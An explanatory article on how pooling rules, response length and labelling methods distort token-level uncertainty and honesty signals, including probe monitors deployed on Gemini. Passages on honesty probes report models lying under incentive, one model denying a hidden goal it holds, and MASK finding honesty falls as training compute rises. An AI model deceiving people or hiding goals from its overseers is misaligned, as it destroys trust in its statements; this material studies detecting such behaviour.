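# How pooling and response length distort token-level uncertainty and honesty signals

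## Token-level signals, response scores and how they are tested

A large language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, it computes intermediate numbers called activations and uses them to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers use both the activations and the probabilities to estimate how much to trust an answer. A low probability may indicate a guess, and a certain pattern of activations may indicate a statement that the model represents as false. A token-level signal is a number computed from these probabilities or activations for each token the model generates.

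Readers, however, usually give a response a single judgment, such as right or wrong, or honest or dishonest, whether it has five tokens or five thousand. To test a token-level signal, a researcher has to reduce its many values to one score per response, then compare those scores with the judgments across many responses to many questions. Both steps can make the signal look better or worse than it is.

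Distorted tests matter in practice because companies already run monitors that read a model's internal activity, and operators who rely on such tests will misjudge how much those monitors miss. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed the deployment of monitors of this kind to detect misuse in user-facing versions of Google's Gemini. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic, gives a reason to expect more of them: newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only the text may catch less.

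### Signals at each token

In an invented example, someone asks a model for a singer's year of birth, and the model answers "born in 2002" in four tokens. The correct year is 2001. The table gives four numbers for each token.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal | Entropy | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| born | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| in | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
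| 02 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.04 | 0.80 |

The surprisal of a generated token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token and log is the natural logarithm. It is zero when p = 1 and grows as p falls.

Entropy describes the whole distribution from which the token came. It is the sum of each candidate's probability times its negative log probability, −Σ p(v) log p(v), over every token v in the vocabulary. If the model gave 0.50 to "02" and 0.25 each to "01" and "03" at the last position, the entropy is 1.04 whichever of the three it produces. Surprisal does depend on which token is produced, and would have been 1.39 for the correct ending, "01", twice the 0.69 for the wrong ending the model gave, "02".

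The names for these signals vary. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) gives the same formula for surprisal but labels it "AvgProb". *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) calls the surprisal of a model's chosen token "token-level perplexity". Other researchers reverse the sign and call the result certainty, so a high number means the model is confident.

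The last column comes from a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Obeso and colleagues use a linear probe that computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations at one token, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. They read the activations about 95% of the way through the network's layers. For training labels, they had a Claude model with web search mark names, dates, citations and similar details in long responses as supported or unsupported. A human annotator agreed with those labels in 84% of 50 sampled cases. A probe can learn the errors in its labels, a risk that surprisal and entropy avoid because they need no training labels.

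None of these numbers isolates doubt about the fact in question. In the example, the remaining 0.10 of probability at the first token may have gone to "She", which could begin the same answer. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured how certainty varies with the type of token in five reasoning models. In every model, average certainty was higher for punctuation, mathematical symbols and digits than for word-like tokens. It was also higher for later pieces of a word than for its first piece, probably because the first piece largely determines the word. A response's average certainty can therefore change with its formatting.

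### From many numbers to one

A pooling rule turns the token-level signals of one response into a single score. Here are the common rules, with the score each would give the example.

| Pooling rule | Score for the response | Surprisal | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | all values added together | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Mean | the sum divided by the number of tokens | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Maximum | the highest value | 0.69 | 0.80 |
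| Last token | the value at the final token | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Window | the highest mean over any two neighbouring tokens | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Learned weights | a weighted mean, here with weights 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

Two standard measures, sequence probability and perplexity, are the sum and mean of surprisal in another form. Multiplying the four token probabilities gives the sequence probability, 0.342, and its negative logarithm is the summed surprisal, 1.07. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal, here 1.31. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tests both measures, along with the mean of the token entropies and a probe that reads only the final answer token. It also tests semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely the probability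 spreads over the groups. Semantic entropy also involves a pooling rule, because it starts from the sequence probability of each sampled answer.

Probe-based monitors have moved toward rules that respond to a few tokens. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) takes the maximum token score, on the reasoning that one hallucinated token is enough to make the answer a hallucination. Kramár and colleagues compare several variants for Gemini. One, an attention probe, computes each token's weight from the activations, so the tokens that count most vary between texts. Another computes a weighted average within each sliding window of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

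There is some evidence that errors are concentrated in a few tokens. Obeso and colleagues point out that in a phrase like "born in 2002", only the final token may be wrong, although the label covers the whole phrase. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) examined responses from four open models in which annotators had marked the exact hallucinated passages. Entropy separated the first token of a hallucinated passage from ordinary tokens fairly well, but did barely better than chance on the tokens after it, which follow from the initial mistake. Taking the mean over the passage blends the first token's signal with the others, while taking the maximum can preserve it. Pooling rules also differ in how they respond to length. For example, a sum of surprisals can only grow as the response gets longer.

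### Labels and AUROC

Testing the score requires a target for it to predict. For uncertainty signals, the target is usually a correctness label, which marks the response as right or wrong. The label can come from a person, a formula that measures the overlap between the response and a reference answer, or a second language model acting as judge.

The choice of correctness measure matters even for a three-word answer. Suppose the reference answer is "born in 2001" and the model gives the same phrase with the wrong year. ROUGE-L, a common overlap measure, finds the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. The texts share two words out of three, so the F1 score, which is the usual summary of ROUGE-L, is 0.67. Several of the studies that Santilli and colleagues list count any score above 0.5 as correct, a threshold this answer passes. A judge model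 would very likely mark it wrong.

Given a score and a label for each response, most studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong response has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half.

For instance, we can score six responses by their mean surprisal. The three wrong responses score 0.60, 0.27 (the example above) and 0.15, and the three right ones score 0.27, 0.20 and 0.10. This gives nine pairs of one wrong and one right response.

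- The wrong response at 0.60 scores higher than all three right ones, which gives 3 points.
- The wrong response at 0.27 ties with one right response and scores higher than two, which gives 2.5 points.
- The wrong response at 0.15 scores higher only than the right one at 0.10, which gives 1 point.

The total is 6.5 out of 9, an AUROC of 0.72. An AUROC of 1 means the score ranks every wrong response above every right one, and random scores would average 0.5. Below 0.5, the score tends to rank right responses above wrong ones.

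AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Perplexity and mean surprisal always have the same AUROC, because one rises whenever the other does. For the same reason, AUROC does not determine the threshold that a working monitor needs in addition to a signal and a pooling rule. With a threshold of 0.25, the monitor in this example would flag two of the three wrong responses and one of the three right ones.

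Studies also differ in what they rank. Obeso and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.87 for linear probes on long responses from Llama-3.3-70B, but they rank individual items such as names and dates, scoring each by the maximum probe score over its tokens. Snel and Oh rank single tokens and report a figure close to 0.8 for the first hallucinated token. Neither figure measures how well the signal would sort whole responses.

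### Being right and being honest

Uncertainty signals and honesty signals both give a number per token, and both may come from a probe. Researchers use an uncertainty signal to estimate whether the answer is right, whereas an honesty signal is meant to show whether the model is asserting what it represents as true, or, in the usual shorthand, what it believes.

If the model in the example represents 2002 as the singer's year of birth, its answer is wrong but honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a human example, a referee who believes in a bribe that does not exist and makes an untrue call in good faith. If the model instead represents 2001 as the year but writes 2002 because its instructions reward it for doing so, the same answer is a lie. A model that represents 2002 as the year but writes 2001 has said something true that it believes to be false. *Telling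 FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) counts this last case as a "knowing falsehood", which its probes are meant to detect.

An honesty label therefore requires evidence of what the model believes, which a reference answer cannot supply. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask a model a question in a setting that gives it a reason to lie, then ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms. If the neutral answers agree with each other, they count as the model's belief. The researchers measure honesty by comparing the statement made under pressure with that belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). A researcher who used correctness as a stand-in for honesty would have concluded that more training compute makes models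 more honest.

Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact. The conversation may establish the fact, for instance through a search result that the model has just read. The model may state the fact once the researchers remove the incentive to lie. Or its training may have required it to learn the fact. They used the third kind to test two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal, though one of them had it. No reader could have told from the text which denial was the lie, but a probe that the team had trained on other material separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995.

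Such labels require assumptions that correctness labels do not. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model's belief may change between contexts, so a neutral question can reveal a belief that the model did not hold under pressure. Ren and colleagues exclude prompts that offer new evidence for this reason, but this removes only the most obvious cause of such changes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) goes further and treats honesty as operationally undefined when researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true.

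### Two confounds

A confound is a third quantity, related to both the score and the label, that can create, inflate, hide or reverse a correlation between them. The two most important confounds here are response length and question difficulty.

Response length can affect both the score and the correctness label. A longer answer has a larger summed surprisal because the sum has more terms, and longer answers may also be wrong more often, or may only be marked wrong more often. In either case, the score can predict the label without carrying information about the particular claim. Honesty data have the same weakness if the lies are longer than the truths. Hollinsworth and colleagues controlled for length and number of messages when they built their training set.

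A hard question can raise the surprisal of every answer to it and lower the share of answers that are right. A score that only separates hard questions from easy ones can therefore reach a high AUROC over a whole benchmark but be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. Zhou and colleagues found that certainty generally distinguished questions from each other better than it distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question.

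## How each pooling rule depends on response length

The sum of a response's surprisals grows with every token, so researchers usually divide it by the number of tokens. This removes one kind of dependence on length but leaves others. Rules that don't divide, such as the maximum, also depend on length.

The table gives scores at three lengths for a response in which one token, perhaps a wrong digit in a date, has a surprisal of 3 and every other token has a surprisal of 0.1. In the formulas, sₜ is the signal at token t and L is the response length.

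| Pooling rule | Formula | 5 tokens | 50 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Σ sₜ | 3.40 | 7.90 | 52.90 |
| Mean | (1/L) Σ sₜ | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Maximum | highest sₜ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Last token | s at t = L | 3.00 or 0.10 | 3.00 or 0.10 | 3.00 or 0.10 |
| Window of three | highest mean of three neighbours | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Softmax weights | Σ wₜsₜ, with wₜ proportional to exp(sₜ) | 2.48 | 0.88 | 0.20 |

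The constant rows are deceptive. Real tokens vary, and the highest of 500 ordinary tokens usually exceeds the highest of 5.

### Sum

If the average surprisal per token is μ, the expected sum for a response of L tokens is Lμ. At 0.1 nats per token, a 5-token response has a sum of 0.5 and a sequence probability of 0.61. A 50-token response has a sum of 5 and a sequence probability of 0.007, although its surprisal per token is the same.

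The bias is always upward for surprisal and entropy, because neither can be negative. Other signals can be biased in either direction. For example, the raw output of a linear probe, before the function σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1, is negative for tokens that the probe classes as safe, so its sum over mostly safe text falls as the response grows.

In the example above, the error adds 2.9 to the sum, as much as 29 ordinary tokens. A correct 35-token answer therefore has a sum of 3.5 and ranks as riskier than a wrong 5-token answer, which has a sum of 3.4.

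One advantage of the sum is that the surprisals of a word's tokens add up to the surprisal of the whole word, so an unlikely name with a surprisal of 2 adds 2 to the sum whether it takes one token or four. Under the mean, the same name contributes an average of 2 per token if it takes one token and 0.5 if it takes four.

### Mean

Dividing the summed surprisal by the response length L removes the sum's steady growth with length, but it also shrinks the signal from an error. If one token has surprisal 3 and the rest have 0.1, the mean is 0.1 + 2.9/L, which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.16 for 50. *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "dilution effect" of perplexity.

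The mean also varies more among short responses. If the token-level signals are independent with variance σ², their mean over L tokens has variance σ²/L. Suppose every signal follows a standard normal distribution, no response contains an error, and a monitor flags responses with a mean above 0.5. It will flag 13% of 5-token responses and 0.02% of 50-token ones. The same share of 5-token responses will fall below −0.5, so the most worrying and most reassuring scores will come mainly from short responses. The average score is zero at every length, so a line fitted to score against length would be flat.

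Correlation between neighbouring tokens slows this narrowing. In the simplest model, where each token's value has correlation ρ with the previous one, the variance of the mean is larger by a factor of about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) found a median correlation of 0.061 for token entropy in short answers (*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*). That would make 50 tokens about as informative as 44 independent ones.

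Some variation does not shrink as L grows. If a response's topic or style raises surprisal throughout, averaging over more tokens only gives a more precise estimate of that raised level.

### Why a trend remains after dividing

Dividing the sum by length fully removes the effect of length only if the sum is proportional to length. If the expected sum is instead a + bL, where L is the response length and a is a fixed amount added to every response's sum, then the expected mean is b + a/L. This falls as length increases whenever a is positive.

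The opening of a response plausibly adds a fixed amount to the summed uncertainty, because the model has many ways to begin an answer and fewer ways to continue it. If that amount is 2 and each token adds another 0.1, the mean is 0.50 for a 5-token response and 0.14 for a 50-token response.

In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) tested how uncertainty changes with response length in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on translation, summarisation and school mathematics. They fitted a straight line to uncertainty against length, using 2,000 random examples from each dataset. Uncertainty based on sequence probability rose with length, while perplexity and mean token entropy fell, even though both divide by length. The great majority of the slopes were statistically significant.

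The translation results are the most useful here because three automatic quality metrics showed almost no change with length in most of the translation datasets. Uncertainty therefore probably does not fall because longer translations are better. The cause cannot be inferred from the slopes, however, and a straight-line fit does not measure the change in spread described above. Vashurin and colleagues correct the scores by subtracting the fitted line.

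The mix of tokens may also make mean surprisal fall with length. Zhou and colleagues found that digits, symbols and punctuation had higher certainty than other tokens under all four measures they tried. Suppose that words have an average surprisal of 0.5 and digits 0.1. A response that is 90% words and 10% digits has a mean of 0.46, and one that is half digits has a mean of 0.30, even if they are equally reliable. If a model writes longer answers when it has to calculate, the mean will fall with length for this reason alone.

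Splitting words into pieces has a similar effect. A response full of long, rare names has many pieces that come after the first in a word, and their low surprisal lowers the response's mean. Zhou and colleagues tried scoring only the first piece of each word, but this did not consistently improve the ranking of responses and questions. The result varied with the model, the dataset and the prediction target.

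In 1897 Karl Pearson warned that two ratios with the same denominator tend to correlate even when the three underlying quantities are unrelated. If all three vary by the same amount relative to their means, the correlation is about 0.5. In 1993 Richard Kronmal repeated the warning and advised researchers who use a ratio in a regression to include its components as separate variables too.

Mean surprisal is a response's total surprisal divided by its length. It can therefore correlate with length, and with any other quantity divided by length, even if it carries no information about errors.

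### Maximum

The maximum avoids dilution, but it rises with response length. If a single value is below x with probability F(x), the highest of L independent values is below x with probability F(x)^L, because all of them must be. For standard normal values, the expected maximum is 1.16 for 5 tokens, 2.25 for 50 and 3.04 for 500. Probe scores cannot exceed 1, so the maxima of long responses cluster just below 1, where tiny differences determine their order.

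False alarms rise sharply with response length. If an ordinary token has probability α of crossing the threshold, the probability that at least one of L tokens crosses it is 1 − (1 − α)^L. With α = 0.1%, this probability is 4.9% for 50 tokens and 63% for 1,000. To keep false alarms at 1% of responses, the threshold would have to change with length, so that α is 0.02% for responses of 50 tokens and 0.001% for responses of 1,000.

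Correlation between tokens lowers the false-alarm rate. If the signal came in runs of ten identical values, 1,000 tokens would act like 100 independent ones, and the rate would be 9.5% rather than 63%. The reduction is small for token entropy, since about 80% of the responses that Villani and colleagues examined showed no more correlation between neighbouring tokens than independent values would. Those responses were short, though, and probe scores may behave differently.

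A shift shared by all tokens in a response also makes the maximum depend less on length. If such shifts account for half of the signal's variance, the expected maxima are 0.82, 1.59 and 2.15 for 5, 50 and 500 tokens. These are lower than before but still rise with length. The correlation between neighbouring tokens within one response does not measure this effect, because the shift moves every token equally.

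### Last token, windows and softmax weights

The last-token rule uses only the final token's value, so extra tokens neither add to the score nor dilute it. Length still affects the score by determining which token comes last. If an answer ends with a full stop, the rule scores the punctuation, which tends to have high certainty regardless of the answer's content. Responses that reach the limit on generated tokens stop mid-sentence, so the rule scores an arbitrary token for the longest responses.

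Token position also matters. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) found hallucinations in 9% of the first six words of sentences, 25% of the middle words and 36% of the last six, across 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. In the reasoning models that Zhou and colleagues tested, the information that separated right answers from wrong ones was also more concentrated near the end of the response. A score taken near the end can therefore be sensible, provided it comes from the answer and not from text after it.

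Qiao and colleagues' window rule uses the lowest mean probability over three consecutive tokens. They argue against using the single lowest token probability because a rare but correct name can trigger it. Averaging probabilities rather than surprisals also limits the influence of very low probabilities. If two tokens in a window each have probability 0.9, lowering the third's from 0.05 to 0.0001 reduces the mean probability only from 0.62 to 0.60 but raises the mean surprisal from 1.07 to 3.14.

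The error adds the same amount to a window's mean at any response length, as the table above shows. But a response of L tokens has L − w + 1 windows of w tokens, so the highest window mean tends to rise with length. It rises more slowly than the highest single-token signal because window means vary less. For independent standard normal signals and w = 3, the expected highest window mean is at most about 0.49 for 5 tokens, 1.29 for 50 and 1.75 for 500. A response with fewer than w tokens has no complete window and needs another rule, such as the plain mean.

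On four question-answering datasets, Qiao and colleagues varied the window from one to eight tokens. AUROC typically peaked at two or three tokens and declined beyond four. With Llama-2-7B, a three-token window barely improved on perplexity on TriviaQA, scoring 0.833 against 0.825. On SQuAD, where the model answers from a passage, the window scored 0.699 and perplexity 0.406, so perplexity tended to rank right answers as riskier than wrong ones. Dilution would produce this reversal if the wrong answers were longer, but other differences between right and wrong answers could also produce it. Both rules did worse on SQuAD with a 7B Qwen model, with the window scoring 0.538 and perplexity 0.383.

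Softmax weighting lies between the mean and the maximum. Each token gets the weight

wₜ = exp(βsₜ) / Σ exp(βsᵤ),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens u in the response, and the score is Σ wₜsₜ. With β = 0 all weights are equal and the score is the mean. As β grows, the score approaches the maximum.

When β is modest, long responses still dilute the signal from a single high-surprisal token. With β = 1, the weight of the token with surprisal 3 falls from 82% in the 5-token example to 27% in the 50-token one and 4% in the 500-token one, because the small weights of the ordinary tokens add up. With β = 3, its weight is still 92% at 500 tokens, but the score behaves much like a maximum. For ordinary tokens with standard normal signals, the expected score rises with length and levels off at β, whereas the expected maximum keeps rising.

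When a monitor learns its token weights instead, its training data partly determines how response length affects it. If the weights must add up to 1, each additional token can still take weight away from the one that matters.

### Where the signal sits

The best pooling rule depends on how many tokens carry evidence of an error. The following calculation compares right and wrong responses that are all 50 tokens long, so length cannot separate them. In this calculation, signals from tokens without such evidence are independent and standard normal.

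| How the wrong response differs | AUROC of the mean | AUROC of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One token is 3 standard deviations higher | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Every token is 0.2 standard deviations higher | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| One token is 1.19 standard deviations higher | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The maximum is much better than the mean at detecting a single strong signal, but much worse at detecting a weak signal spread over the response. Both results change with response length. At 500 tokens, the AUROC for the single strong signal is about 0.70 with the maximum and 0.54 with the mean, while the mean detects the spread-out signal almost perfectly.

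The last row corresponds to Snel and Oh's result for the first token of a hallucinated passage. They found an AUROC of nearly 0.8 for that token against ordinary ones, which implies a difference of about 1.19 standard deviations if the signals are normal. Such a signal helps identify which of two given tokens is hallucinated. It is much weaker for sorting whole responses, because the highest value among 50 ordinary tokens will usually exceed the hallucinated token's value. Real entropies are far from normal, so the exact figures would differ, but a token-level AUROC of 0.8 does not imply a response-level AUROC close to 0.8.

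Snel and Oh found the same pattern in the first, second and later hallucinated passages of a response. The median passage was six to eight tokens long, so even if a passage were located perfectly, most of the tokens averaged would carry little signal. When they computed AUROC within each response, the value for the first hallucinated token varied widely between responses, so a rule that relies on this token will work well on some responses and fail on others.

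These findings favour a rule that can respond to one token, while Qiao and colleagues got their best results from windows of two or three tokens. Snel and Oh measured entropy in responses with hallucinated passages, whereas Qiao and colleagues measured the probability of the chosen tokens in answers to short questions. The best window may depend on the signal and the task.

Choosing the right tokens can matter more than choosing between a mean and a maximum. Yeh and colleagues labelled 18,785 short units of text, such as names, dates and phrases, and scored each by the mean over its tokens. The units averaged only 1.63 words, so most had few other tokens to dilute a high score. Even so, surprisal and entropy from Llama 3 8B reached an AUROC of only 0.57. A score that weights tokens by their relevance to the sentence's meaning reached 0.67. Focus, which uses only keywords, adjusts for how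 common each word is, and carries uncertainty forward from earlier tokens, reached 0.78.

Part of that improvement may come from recognising the type of word. In these biographies the hallucination rate was 36% for numbers and 31% for proper nouns, but 12% for prepositions and similar words. A detector that flagged numbers and names would therefore beat chance without measuring uncertainty. The Llama model was also scoring text that ChatGPT had written, so the signals did not measure ChatGPT's uncertainty.

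The high error rate for numbers is hard to reconcile with the high certainty that Zhou and colleagues found for digits. Their data came from mathematical and scientific reasoning, where many digits repeat or follow from earlier ones. If digits were also highly certain in biographies, numbers would make a response look more reliable under a plain mean, even though numbers are where errors are most common.

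### When dividing by length helps, hurts or hardly matters

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, compared uncertainty scores with and without length normalisation, using groups of translation models and speech-recognition models. In one test, they replaced outputs with the correct text, starting with the most uncertain, and measured how quickly the average quality improved. A result of 100 meant that uncertainty ranked the outputs perfectly by quality, and 0 meant that it was uninformative.

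Normalising for length helped in every case in this test. On meeting recordings, a kind of speech unfamiliar to these models, summed surprisal scored 27 and mean surprisal scored 67. On English-to-German translation, summed surprisal scored 31 and mean surprisal scored 47.

The speech study measured quality by word error rate, which divides errors by the number of words in the reference transcript. Mean surprisal divides by the length of nearly the same text, so some of the gain may come from the shared denominator that Pearson warned about. This is harmless for finding transcripts with many errors per word, but misleading for finding transcripts that contain any error.

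Length normalisation worsened results in a different test, which was to recognise input that the models had not learned to handle. When given French sentences, the English-to-German models copied much of the French into the output with high confidence. Summed entropy separated French input from ordinary English input with an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.27 for mean entropy. Normalising also lowered the AUROC of a measure of disagreement among the models from 0.88 to 0.80.

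Malinin and Gales suggest this probably happens because the models are more likely to fail to copy at least one token in a longer sentence. Their uncertainty jumps at that token, but the mean hides the jump among many confidently copied tokens. German input also led to copying, but for that input normalisation improved the disagreement measures and made the two entropy measures slightly worse.

Dividing by length may make almost no difference for short answers. *UMPIRE* (Lau, Dao and colleagues, 2026) samples several answers from a model that accepts images, audio or video. Its score adds two terms, one for how widely the answers differ in meaning and one for the average of 1 − p, where p is an answer's sequence probability. On five sets of questions about images, replacing p with the length-normalised p^(1/L) changed the AUROC by 0.01 or less, sometimes up and sometimes down. Short answers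 leave little variation in length to correct, and p affects only one of the two terms.

Without normalisation, the 1 − p term carries almost no information for long responses. Lau and colleagues also tested reasoning responses that averaged 1,740 tokens. At a surprisal of 0.1 per token, a response of that length has a sequence probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷⁶, so 1 − p is effectively 1 for every response. The normalised probability is 0.90, so the term can still vary between responses. With normalisation, their score had AUROCs of 0.745 and 0.740 on two datasets, about 0.02 above the best competing method. They did not include the unnormalised score in the comparison, so the results don't show how much of that performance came from normalising.

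### Comparing whole distributions

Another approach is to keep all the token-level signals and compare their distribution with that of a typical correct response. A response with a few very uncertain tokens and one with many slightly uncertain tokens can have the same mean uncertainty but different distributions.

Villani and colleagues tested this idea with ten models and eight question-answering datasets, which gave 80 combinations of 500 responses each. In each combination, they compared the entropies of all tokens in hallucinated responses with those in the other responses. The two distributions differed significantly in 72 of the 80 combinations, though the median difference between their means was small, at 0.19 standard deviations. After the researchers removed the difference in means, the shapes of the distributions still differed significantly in all 80.

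That last result is less surprising than it sounds, because entropy cannot fall below zero and many tokens lie close to it. If hallucinated responses simply contain a larger share of uncertain tokens, the mean rises while the cluster near zero stays where it is, so the shape of the distribution also changes. Pooling the tokens also gives long responses more influence, since a response of 100 tokens counts twenty times as much as one of 5.

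When the comparison is turned into a score for a single response, the score depends on length again. One option is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of a response's entropies and that of the reference tokens. Even for an ordinary response, this distance falls roughly as 1/√L, because a few tokens never match a smooth distribution closely. A short response can therefore look abnormal by chance. In the experiments, this kind of test had a median AUROC of 0.555, compared with 0.652 for mean entropy and 0.562 for response length alone.

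Villani and colleagues prefer a simpler score that combines two pooling rules:

√(F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy)),

where F(x) is the share of reference tokens with an entropy of x or less. Converting entropies to shares in this way puts different models on a common scale, but it does not remove the effect of length on the maximum. If an ordinary response has L independent tokens, the expected value of F(maximum entropy) is L/(L + 1), which is 0.83 for 5 tokens and 0.98 for 50. Raising that factor to the power L would remove the dependence for independent tokens.

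The combined score had a median AUROC of 0.653, only 0.001 above mean entropy. It did best of the seven scores in 43 of the 80 combinations, so adding the maximum often helped, but usually by very little. These AUROCs come from the same 500 responses that supplied the reference distribution, so performance on new responses could be lower.

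## When the correctness label also depends on length

Most pooling rules make a score depend on response length. Some automatic labelling methods make the correctness label depend on length too, by marking long correct answers as wrong. Santilli and colleagues call this mutual bias, meaning that the score and the label's errors depend on the same third variable.

### Random errors and shared errors

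Labelling errors do limited damage when they are unrelated to the score. In an appendix, Santilli and colleagues work out what happens when we randomly draw one response labelled right and one labelled wrong.

- If both labels are correct, the score ranks the pair as the labels do with probability A, its true AUROC.
- If both labels are mistaken, the pair is the wrong way round, and the score agrees with the labels with probability 1 − A.
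- If only one label is mistaken, the responses are really both right or both wrong, and the score agrees with the labels half the time.

Let a be the share of responses labelled right that really are right, and b the share of those labelled wrong that really are wrong. The measured AUROC is then

A·ab + (1 − A)(1 − a)(1 − b) + 0.5[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b],

which simplifies to 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(a + b − 1).

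If a and b are both 0.9, detectors with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 appear to have AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.66. Both values move toward 0.5, but the better detector still ranks first. The order would reverse only if a + b were less than 1, which would mean the labels were worse than chance.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar formula, A(1 − 2p) + p, for labels that each flip with probability p. The two formulas agree when half the responses are right. When wrong responses are rare, the same error rate distorts the AUROC more, because mislabelled right responses make up a large part of the "wrong" group. If 10% of responses are wrong and 10% of labels flip, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.65.

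The calculation no longer holds when the labelling errors depend on the score. If the labelling method tends to mark wrong responses with low risk scores as correct and right responses with high risk scores as incorrect, the measured AUROC will be higher than the true one. If the errors follow the opposite pattern, it will be lower. The size of the distortion differs between detectors, so it can change their ranking. Collecting more data does not remove the distortion.

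Since a detector and a labelling method usually run separately, Santilli and colleagues reason that any link between them must come from the question or the response. Length is the best-documented source, but they also suggest rare words, which can both raise surprisal and reduce overlap with the reference answer.

### How word overlap penalises long answers

ROUGE-L F1 measures the overlap between a response and a reference answer as the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response in the same order, and precision is the share of the response's words that match.

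If the reference answer is one word and a correct reply of n words contains it, recall is 1 and precision is 1/n, so F1 is 2/(n + 1). A five-word reply scores 0.33 and a six-word reply 0.29. With a threshold of 0.3, which several studies use, every correct reply of six or more words is labeled "wrong". With a threshold of 0.5, every correct reply of four or more words is. For a reference of k words, F1 is 2k/(n + k), and correct replies fail the 0.3 threshold when they are more than about 5.7 times as long as the reference. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that most reference answers in common question-answering datasets have only one or two words.

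Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) report in *The Illusion of Progress* that a model, when asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, replied with a twelve-word sentence that named Jane Austen and gave the publication date, 1813. The reference answer was "1813", so the reply's F1 score was 0.15.

Lowering the threshold creates the opposite problem, because more wrong answers pass. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared automatic labels with human ones for 900 answers from three small open models. The thresholds that agreed best with the human labels were only 0.03 to 0.07, and even these agreed poorly. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.40 to 0.48, compared with 0.81 between two human annotators. For the model with the longest answers, the best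 threshold failed 6 correct answers and passed 83 wrong ones.

Such errors can make length look like a strong detector of wrong answers. In the following example, half of all answers are correct, half are long, and length is unrelated to correctness. The labelling method marks every long correct answer as wrong and makes no other mistakes.

| Share of answers | Length | Truth | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
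| 25% | short | right | right |
| 25% | long | right | wrong |
| 25% | short | wrong | wrong |
| 25% | long | wrong | wrong |

Every answer labelled right is short, and two-thirds of those labelled wrong are long. When answers are ranked by length, a long answer always ranks above a short one, and two short answers are equally likely to rank in either order. The AUROC of length is therefore 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.83 against the labels, but 0.5 against the truth.

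A real detector does worse in this test than one that only counts words. If its true AUROC is 0.80 and its score doesn't depend on length, the labelling errors are random with respect to its score. With a = 1 and b = 2/3, its measured AUROC is then 0.70. A score that fell with length would get 0.17.

### Rankings that change with the labelling method

Two research groups have tested how much this matters for published detectors. In an initial workshop paper, *On a Spurious Interaction Between Uncertainty Scores and Answer Evaluation Metrics*, Santilli, Xiong and colleagues (2024) reproduced two evaluation protocols from earlier studies that had reached conflicting conclusions. One protocol used word overlap to label answers as correct, and the other used a judge model. Santilli's group attributed the conflict to response length, which affected both the uncertainty scores and the overlap labels.

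The 2025 study is much larger. Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four question-answering datasets, using answers from four models of about 7 billion parameters: Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral. They kept the answers and uncertainty scores fixed and changed only the correctness labels, using seven labelling methods. Some methods measured word overlap, and some compared embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning. Others used a judge model, either a large Qwen model with a prompt or AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts agree.

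Changing the labels affected both the AUROCs of the uncertainty methods and their ranking. Sequence probability, perplexity and probes moved the most. Two baselines that used only answer length, in tokens or characters, were competitive under overlap and embedding labels but ranked last under judge labels. Santilli and colleagues suspect that sequence probability ranked high in an earlier benchmark because of the same length bias.

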